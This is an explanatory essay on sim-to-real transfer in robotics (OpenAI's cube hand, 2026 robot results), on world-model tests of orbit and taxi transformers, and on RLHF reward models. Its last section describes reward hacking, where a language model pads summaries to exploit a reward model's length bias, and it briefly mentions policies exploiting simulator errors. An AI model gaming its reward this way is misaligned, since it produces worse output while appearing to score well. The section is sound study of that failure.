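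Their new method, automatic domain randomisation, widens the ranges as the policy improves. Training begins with a single set of values based on measurements of the real equipment. From time to time, the program fixes one setting, such as the size of the cube, at the top or bottom of its current range and draws the others at random. It then runs the policy and records how many moves succeed. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them and moves the end outwards by a fixed step if the average is high, or back in if it is low. By the end of training, the cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth.

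The training ran for months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and totaled roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. The researchers then tested each policy in ten trials on the real hand. In each trial, the hand had to scramble a solved cube with a fixed sequence of 26 turns and 17 flips, which is about as hard as solving a cube with that scramble.

| Training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average successful moves | Trials reaching half the sequence | Trials completing it |
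|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, several months, best policy | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same best policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

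OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports that its best policy had a success rate of 60 percent for scrambles that take 15 face turns to undo and 20 percent for the hardest possible ones, which take 26. Both figures come from only ten trials and used a cube with built-in sensors. The hand did much worse when it relied on cameras alone.

In the table, wider ranges coincide with longer training on more computers, so their effects can't be separated. A simpler task, turning a plain block to one requested position after another, allows a fairer comparison. A policy with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged slightly fewer in simulation, 40.5, but 13.3 on the real hand, so choosing between them by simulated score would have meant choosing the one that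 did worse on the real hand.

A policy that transfers successfully from simulation to a real robot may not keep performing well there. The block policy from OpenAI's earlier project initially averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but only 4.0 when the researchers ran it again after modifying the hand and other equipment.

Randomisation also reduced the real-world errors of the network that located the cube in camera images. When the network was trained on rendered pictures without randomised lighting, colours and camera positions, it misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomisation, the average errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

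### Why randomisation works and when it fails

If the ranges are wide enough, some combination of settings inside them, $e^*$, makes the simulator behave much like the real world:

$$f_{\text{sim}}(x, u, e^*) \approx f_{\text{real}}(x, u).$$

The real hand is then one more variation for the policy, much as a new CoinRun level is for an agent that has practised on thousands of others. Nobody has to know the value of $e^*$. In the hammer example, practice with friction from 0.4 to 1.0 would push the policy to squeeze with at least 6.1 newtons, which is more than enough for the real handle. The drawback is that the policy would grip most handles more tightly than it needs to.

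A policy with memory can partly avoid that drawback by detecting which variation it is in. It could hold the hammer lightly, then tighten its grip if the hammer slipped. Akkaya and colleagues found this kind of adjustment in the cube policy. Across 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. Flips temporarily slowed again if the researchers wiped the policy's memory or abruptly changed the physics. A separate small network could also predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of a trial and over 80 percent within ten seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50 to 60 percent, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the faces. The real hand tended to drop the cube early in a trial, and the researchers think this was because the policy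 had not yet adapted.

Randomising a simulator's settings doesn't help with an effect that no setting can produce. In OpenAI's original simulator, the last two joints of each finger bent by about the same amount, but in the real hand, the segment nearer the palm bends first. Varying the weight of the cube or the friction of the fingertips would not recreate that order, so the researchers rebuilt the simulated fingers with an extra tendon and pulleys, and performance improved significantly. To cover effects they hadn't thought of, they used randomly generated neural networks to disturb the simulation. Similarly, if the simulator in the hammer example leaves out the jolt from each blow, changing $\mu$ won't add it, and a grip strong enough to hold the hammer may still fail when the hammer hits a nail.

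An unfamiliar disturbance can still resemble something from training. The researchers put a rubber glove on the robot hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. In each case the hand still completed several turns and flips, although the researchers did not report success rates. A glove mostly changes friction and the shape of the fingers, so its effects may have been within the range the policy had practised.

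### Other ways to get practice

A company can avoid simulated physics through teleoperation, in which a person operates a real robot and a policy is trained to imitate the recordings. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that the data match what the robot can physically do, because the same robot produced them. But every hour of recording takes a robot and an operator, which makes large collections expensive. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they are poor at demonstrating delicate work. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

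A robot can also learn by trial and error on the real task, which avoids errors caused by an inaccurate simulator. Zhang and Anwar, researchers at the University of Southern California, argue for using this method to turn general robot policies into specialists. *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning* describes RL-100, a system that begins by imitating people and then practises on the real robot to become faster and more reliable. The robot maker Humanoid reports in *KinetIQ Ascend* that its robots' performance improved predictably with more training time.

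Practice on real robots is slow, however, and people have to put objects back, recover from failures and maintain the machines. A hundred real hands working day and night would need 130 years to gather as much experience as OpenAI's cube policy did. Real-world practice is therefore most practical for a policy that already succeeds fairly often, which is one reason to start with imitation.

Real-to-sim-to-real methods rebuild a specific real scene as a simulation, train a policy there and transfer it to the real robot. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes such a system from SceniX, a company that had just joined World Labs. The system records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some task demonstrations, and reconstructs them as an interactive scene. In one check, a simulated and a real two-armed robot packed a box using the same fixed series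 of movements, and the motion of the objects closely matched. The system then varies the clutter, lighting, physics and camera positions to produce thousands of versions of the scene for practice.

World Labs reports that policies trained only in these simulations worked directly on several kinds of robot and could run for hours. It also reports that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on real robots, unlike tests in OpenAI's block simulator. These are early results from the system's developer. The company says the policies used no real-world training data, but building the simulations required recordings of the real task. *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published earlier in Lee's Understanding AI, argues that accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world data.

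AI may reduce the work of rebuilding scenes in simulation. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reported in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that a user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot. The model calibrated the cameras, reconstructed the scene and estimated its physical properties in MuJoCo, the physics simulator OpenAI had used for the cube. The resulting simulation could replay the robot's actions and model contact between objects. This single demonstration doesn't show how often the method works.

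A learned video simulator is a network trained on recordings to predict what the camera will show after each action. A policy can practise inside those predictions, so nobody has to write physics equations for a crumpled shirt or a glass of wine. But a convincing picture can contain wrong physics, and reinforcement learning may reward a policy for exploiting the error. The training videos may also show too few failures. World Labs argues that even internet-scale video does not systematically cover the physical properties and failure conditions that robots need to learn about. A network trained on few videos of dropped glasses has little basis for predicting how one falls. *The Three Eras of Robot Learning* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether robots can learn from simulated futures before they act.

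Generated video has a less demanding use as extra training data. A robot-arm course that ends with NVIDIA's *Conclusion* teaches this alongside domain randomisation, mixing in real recordings, and estimating how real motors differ from simulated ones. Used this way, the video mainly adds realistic visual variety, so it does less to fix errors in contact and friction.

### Robot results in 2026

Robots improved quickly in 2026, but the results varied widely even between similar tasks. In July, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that includes vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the company's results for a humanoid with multi-fingered hands. It succeeded 92 percent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 percent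 at screwing one in, and 32 percent at a dustpan task. More encouragingly, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that a smaller model in the family could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version in November as the company's most capable model of this type. It was used on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One model tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time.

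The trial was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose the number of attempts or the speed of the line. If the figure applies to individual brackets, a robot that handles 500 in a shift would get about 20 wrong. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said performance fell only slightly on the real production line after a few weeks of additional training. This is good evidence of transfer to a factory, though for a narrow task the system had prepared for.

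General-purpose language models have also become surprisingly good at controlling robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with impressive results after five iterations. In tests reported by 机器之心, the model put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. It chose where the hand should go, and conventional software calculated the joint movements. When it controlled a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands per second, it was too slow, and the robot ran for only five seconds.

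The robotics company XDOF runs a broader test in which real two-armed robots attempt each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt in this test. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

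Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice episodes per task and can keep only the notes and code it writes. It is then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. These changes test whether a model can apply what it has just learned to a new room. Because the whole test takes place in simulation, it can't measure how much performance would drop on a real robot.

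Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks. On the five that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent over one year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking. However, robots remain slow, and most of the real-robot tasks Playground tracks are still unsolved.

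### Two views of what simulation can do next

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder expects robot training to move from large-scale imitation to reinforcement learning, as language model training did. Robots that learn only by imitation are often unreliable, and Vedder thinks it is impractical for people to keep correcting them on every new task. Vedder sees the missing step as reinforcement learning in conventional physics simulators that recreate real scenes. Starting with imitation of people may also make a policy less likely to settle on a strange technique, as the 2017 hammering experiment suggests.

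GPT-6 Astra gives some support to the first part of this plan. Vedder says it was the first publicly released vision-language model trained to predict both first-person human recordings and teleoperation data, and credits that training for its robot skills. 机器之心 says the model needs no specialised robot training. Both accounts can be true if "specialised" means training for a particular robot or task. If Vedder is right, the model's success shows the value of large-scale imitation and is weaker evidence that skills learned from text and computer work carry over to robots.

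There is less evidence for the simulation step. World Labs' results are the best support for it, but Humanoid reports gains from reinforcement learning without any simulator. Robots may well need the extra practice that Vedder describes but get most of it on real hardware. Simulation is hard to use for tasks like fitting the puzzle piece, which GPT-6 Astra usually failed to do. These tasks need repeated practice at controlling contact, and simulators reproduce contact less reliably than anything else.

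Lee is more doubtful and thinks most economically valuable robot work resembles hammering more than walking, so companies must rely on real-world data that is slow and expensive to collect. Lee does not expect general-purpose robots to be ready for widespread commercial use within a few years. The Rubik's Cube hand is a partial counterexample, because its policy learned to handle a complicated object in a simulator that did not closely match the real one. But it needed an enormous amount of practice and still failed on most full scrambles.

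Recent progress is a bigger problem for Lee's forecast. Lee gives folding a T-shirt as an example of a task that can't yet be simulated well enough for training. About two weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra was reported to have spread out a T-shirt using a real robot. Spreading out a shirt is easier than folding it, and nothing in the result suggests that the skill came from simulation. Lee may therefore be right about simulators but still underestimate how fast robots will improve by other means.

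Lee extends the argument to office work. Go, programming and mathematics have exact rules, so practice in a training environment closely matches the real task. In mathematics, for example, a program can check whether a proof written in the language Lean is valid. Most office jobs involve clients, colleagues and events in the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. Lee therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption across other professions in 2027 or 2028.

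The comparison with robots is imperfect because language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they can imitate a customer's messages far better than a physics engine can imitate a balloon. But small errors could still matter. If simulated customers answer ten questions and real ones leave after three, an agent will learn to ask too many, just as the robot learned too loose a grip. Designers could vary the simulated customers' patience, but only if they realised that it mattered. Long-term effects, such as whether a client still trusts the firm a year later, are harder to reproduce.

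Uneven progress in office work may also reflect how much harm errors do, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan emphasises in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He found early AI research tools more useful than shopping agents because a flawed report does less damage than a wrong purchase. An online shop is fairly easy to copy for training, so Lee's explanation alone would not predict that difference. Sales emails that a person checks before sending would help distinguish between the two explanations, because customers are hard to simulate but a bad draft does little harm. If agents trained in simulation still write poor emails, that would favour Lee's account.

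## Models trained on simulated orbits and taxi routes

Orbits and street routes are easier to study than a robot hand's grip because the rules behind them are known. Simulated planets obey Newton's law of gravity exactly, and a street map fixes which turns are possible. Researchers can train a model to predict what comes next in an orbit or route, then check whether it has also learned the rule behind the data. When a robot hand drops a cube, it is hard to say which general principle the policy failed to learn, because nobody has written down what makes a good grip.

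A model can predict accurately without learning the structure underlying its data. In the 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravity. Those laws also answered questions the ellipses left open, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. Researchers say a model has a "world model" if it has learned this kind of underlying structure, though they also use the term for learned simulators in which agents practise.

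### The orbit experiment

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. This gave them 20 billion tokens, the small units of data that a language model processes. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the model predicted a position by choosing bins, much as a language model chooses words.

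The model predicted orbits in solar systems outside its training data with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would not move.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

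Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the star, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. The researchers first gave the model the correct forces at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of the real solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the predictions.

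| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{\frac{1}{r}+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos\!\left(\sin\!\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ |
| 4 | $\sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance, so they give a planet the same force however far it is from its star. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model. Probably no short formula described its predictions, and the regression fitted something different to each sample.

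For comparison, the researchers built an ideal learner, or oracle, that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar labelled cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions returned Newton's law for all five samples, so the method can find the law when the predictions follow it.

The oracle had an advantage because the transformer had to infer masses from motion. A planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so its positions reveal little about $m_1$. To help, the researchers gave the transformer two correct forces from each test system. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motion reveals more about both masses. Symbolic regression still gave an incorrect formula, $m_1/e^{r}$.

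### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a model might fail to predict it for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test called the inductive bias probe. Any learner that generalises from a few examples has to treat some new cases as alike. If it has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should treat two orbits as alike when they are in the same physical state, meaning they have the same masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

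The researchers invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of positions and velocities. They fine-tune the trained model on 100 examples of this quantity and record its predictions for orbits outside those examples. Then they go back to the original model and repeat the process with another invented quantity, until they have 100 fine-tuned copies. For any two orbits $x_i$ and $x_j$, they calculate how closely the copies' predictions agree:

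$$I(x_i, x_j) = -\frac{1}{100}\sum_{d=1}^{100}\bigl(\hat m_d(x_i) - \hat m_d(x_j)\bigr)^2$$

Here $\hat m_d(x_i)$ is copy $d$'s prediction for orbit $x_i$. A score of zero means every copy gave the two orbits the same value.

Suppose planets A and B have the same mass, orbit identical stars, and now have the same position relative to their stars and the same velocity. An astronomer has recorded A every week and B every six months, so their sequences of past positions look quite different. Planet C, also recorded every six months, is in a different state. In made-up units, A and B are at distance 3 with speed 1, and C is at distance 1 with speed 2. The table shows how two learners might respond to two invented tasks.

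| Learner | Invented quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the physical state | 2 × distance + speed | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Uses the physical state | distance − speed | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Misled by the recording interval | 2 × distance + speed | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Misled by the recording interval | distance − speed | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Over these two tasks, the first learner scores 0 for A and B, which are in the same state, and −9 for B and C, which are not. The second scores −4 for A and B and 0 for B and C, so it treats B like C rather than like A, which shares its state. The probe doesn't measure whether the predictions are right, because many guesses are reasonable after 100 examples. A learner that answered 6 for both A and B would have treated them alike even if 6 were wrong.

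The orbit model did poorly compared with an oracle that worked directly from the state. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

The researchers also tried the probe on simpler worlds. In one, an agent moves along a short line of positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes Vafa comparing this to a frog jumping between lily pads. The models did well with few positions but worse as the number rose to five. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 on a measure of whether a model treats move sequences the same when they end in the same position, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An older type of network scored 0.78. Both always predicted legal moves.

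Results from the board game Othello suggest that such models learn which next moves are legal rather than the full state of the board. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and telling them apart does little to improve the predictions of a model trained only to predict the next move.

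### The taxi experiment

The same research group had earlier found that models could predict routes through a city well without accurately learning its street layout. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way street segments. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the models never saw a map. One model trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after small random changes to street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks.

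The models gave valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of new pairs of start and destination. The first model's routes were the shortest possible in 97 percent of cases.

However, a high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence. In the researchers' example, a version of Connect 4 has 1,000 rows and players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because a column is rarely full, yet it has no information about the board. The researchers therefore checked longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes are possible after both. On a score for this, where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model got 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50.

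The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 rides that the random-walk model generated, using real streets wherever possible. The map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When they instead started with correct routes and added random errors as often as the model made them, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors followed some pattern.

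The last test imitated detours, such as those caused by closed roads. At each turn, with a set probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal one. They always left enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that stayed valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
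| Shortest with altered street lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest-route training sequences average about 41 tokens. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides that long would have at least one. The model's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour probably ruined most of the rides that had one. The random-walk model's training data included all kinds of unhelpful positions, which probably explains why it handled detours so much better.

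### Whether the tests miss knowledge

One objection to the orbit study is that the model never needed Newton's law in training. A model that continues ellipses can predict these orbits as well as one that calculates forces, just as "go right" and "go to the coin" score equally well during CoinRun training. This explains why the model didn't learn the law, but the result still counts as a failure because the study tested whether a model that predicts well also learns the law.

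These were also small models trained from scratch on one kind of data, whereas general language models are trained on text that includes physics textbooks. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro data from five orbits. For each orbit, the models received 450 positions and the correct force at ten of them. They were asked for the missing values without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, so training on text about the law of gravitation was not enough for these models to recognise where it applied. All three models date from 2025, and the result is weak evidence about what current ones can do.

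A more serious objection is that fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged. The researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the force from the network's internal activity. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. The same kind of formula applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force easier to extract. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning examples all had stars of the same mass, and training on them weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance.

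This is good evidence that the original test underestimated what the model contained. But a linear probe can read a quantity that the model doesn't use. Symbolic regression on the probe's readings also found only part of the law. It produced a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover term involving distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies $1/r^2$ by both masses. And developers often adapt models by fine-tuning, so knowledge that fine-tuning erases is of limited help on a new task.

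In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) tested whether the random-walk taxi model uses its internal signal of location by changing that signal. The model's internal activity identified the current intersection at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of intersections. The researchers altered this activity to indicate a different intersection, one move from the destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the correct turn for the false location in more than half of the trials. It therefore had a usable map, even though the streets in the reconstruction were tangled.

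Most of the model's mistakes came from losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and the signal for the current one weakens late in a long ride when the destination is still far away. Such positions made up 0.1 percent of positions in ordinary rides but 5.4 percent in the map-reconstruction test. When the signal is weak, the pattern for a wrong intersection can cause a turn that doesn't exist at the real one. Continually strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with only legal turns from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. It raised success on a severe detour test from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, so weak position signals explain only part of the failures on that test.

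The original conclusion holds up better for the other two taxi models. Only 12.7 percent of intersections met the same 90 percent standard in the shortest-route model, and only 17.1 percent did in the model trained with altered street lengths. Both models internally represented roughly which direction the destination was in. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the training data mattered more than the network's design or training objective.

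### Changing the model's built-in preferences

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model had missed the law, and first examined the 7,000 coordinate bins. At the start of training, the model has no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after training, a linear probe recovered coordinates from the model's codes for the bins with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared blurred. A model needs accurate positions to calculate the distance used in Newton's law.

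They replaced the bins with exact coordinates. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the model became less sensitive to its own small errors. With these changes and a history of 100 positions, the model became good at predicting orbits in Kepler's way, from the shape of the ellipse. Linear probes could recover that shape from the model's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

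The researchers then cut the history to two positions. In Newtonian mechanics, over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms project the planet forward at its current velocity, and the last adds the acceleration $a_t$ caused by gravity. A model given only two positions has no long history to fit an ellipse to, so it has to compute the acceleration. The R² for force rose to about 0.999.

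This worked partly because the star's pull was the same in every simulated system. Two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not its star's mass, so the model would lack information it needs in the original study, where the solar systems varied. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipses. An earlier network by Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

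Less drastic changes have produced smaller gains. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained taxi models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. In a comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, a probe could recover 94.8 percent of street connections from models trained this way, up from 81.9 percent, but success on the detour test rose only from 77.5 to 78.5 percent.

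Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and next-token training for their orbit models but added other training tasks, including reporting the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, that task cut the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14, in units based on the distance from the Earth to the sun. In two of the five runs, however, the model did not beat one trained to report a quantity that changes along the orbit, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning about a conserved quantity.

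Another version used positions relative to the star and learned to predict changes in its own internal state. After fine-tuning on 25 known forces per orbit, its predicted force directions matched the true ones with an average score of 0.544, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.337 for the ordinary model. It still did better when the researchers doubled the star's mass, scoring 0.413 against 0.271, but these figures come from a single pretraining run.

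More accurate forecasts did not always follow physical laws more closely. A version that calculated how the bodies moved relative to each other had less than a third of the position error of a simpler model, but angular momentum in its forecasts drifted further from the correct constant value.

The follow-up studies establish that transformers can represent a street map or a gravitational force, and that failing a behavioural test doesn't prove a model lacks the representation. They have not shown that accurate prediction reliably leads a model to a law it can apply to new tasks. In the orbit studies, researchers also knew the law in advance and could choose training changes and probes to suit it, which a scientist looking for an unknown law could not do.

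## Reward models trained on human comparisons

In the orbit studies, researchers could check a model's predictions against Newton's law. No formula defines a good summary or a helpful reply, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on a reward model's scores. This requires the reward model to transfer to text that no person has judged, and the language model to transfer to requests unlike those it trained on.

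### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 123,000 posts whose writers had added short summaries. A weakness of training models to imitate these summaries is that it doesn't distinguish important errors, such as a made-up fact, from unimportant ones, such as a different synonym.

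The researchers then hired people to compare pairs of summaries of the same post, and collected nearly 65,000 comparisons. The reward model reads a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and outputs a score, $r(x,y)$. A logistic function turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer summary A to summary B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

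If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions or the loss. The researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged zero.

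The last step is reinforcement learning on these scores. The full reward also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training writes summary $y$, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model writes it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model in training is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a summary, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with $\lambda = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.15. The average of this logarithm over the outputs of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty encourages varied outputs and keeps them similar to those that people have judged.

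People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback over the Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate summaries. Part of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. After the researchers adjusted for length, people still preferred the summaries of their 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65 percent of the time, roughly five points less than before the adjustment.

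### The test on news articles

Stiennon and colleagues next tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. On a seven-point quality scale, the larger model did almost as well as a model fine-tuned on news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long. Models that had only imitated Reddit summaries did significantly worse. However, human judges preferred the first three sentences of an article to the dataset's own summary, so a model trained to imitate those summaries was a weak baseline.

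The reward model also transferred to news summaries, where it agreed with people on 66.5 percent of pairs, while people agreed with each other on 66.9 percent. It was sensitive to meaning too. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a Reddit summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2 percent of the time. Leaving out the main point or reversing who did what is a fault in any summary, which may explain why judgments about summaries of Reddit posts were useful for news.

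One flaw in the reward model was a bias towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. Such a bias does limited harm when the reward model only ranks existing summaries, but it matters more when a language model is trained for thousands of steps to raise the score the reward model gives it.

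### Why optimisation makes a reward model unreliable

Suppose people compare short summaries of landlords' letters and usually prefer the longer ones, because the shorter ones leave out the rent increase. A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to reward length itself. The language model trained with that reward model then writes longer and longer summaries, eventually exceeding any length that people judged. At that point the extra words are only padding, but they still raise the score. The comparisons were correct, but they covered only short summaries, which the language model no longer writes.

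Stiennon and colleagues trained models with weaker and weaker drift penalties. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they preferred summaries with lower scores. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

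Some disappointment is inevitable even without such drift, because picking the highest score partly picks the luckiest error. If a score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution, then an output that scores $s$ points above average has an expected true quality above average of

$$s \times \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality})+\text{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

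If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, an output that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. True quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error alone can't explain why summaries get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) attributes the decline mainly to outputs moving outside the reward model's training data.

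To measure the decline, the researchers needed far more judgments than they could buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They could then optimise against a proxy and see how the gold score changed.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling then depends only on $n$:

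$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score closely follows

$$\text{gain} = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

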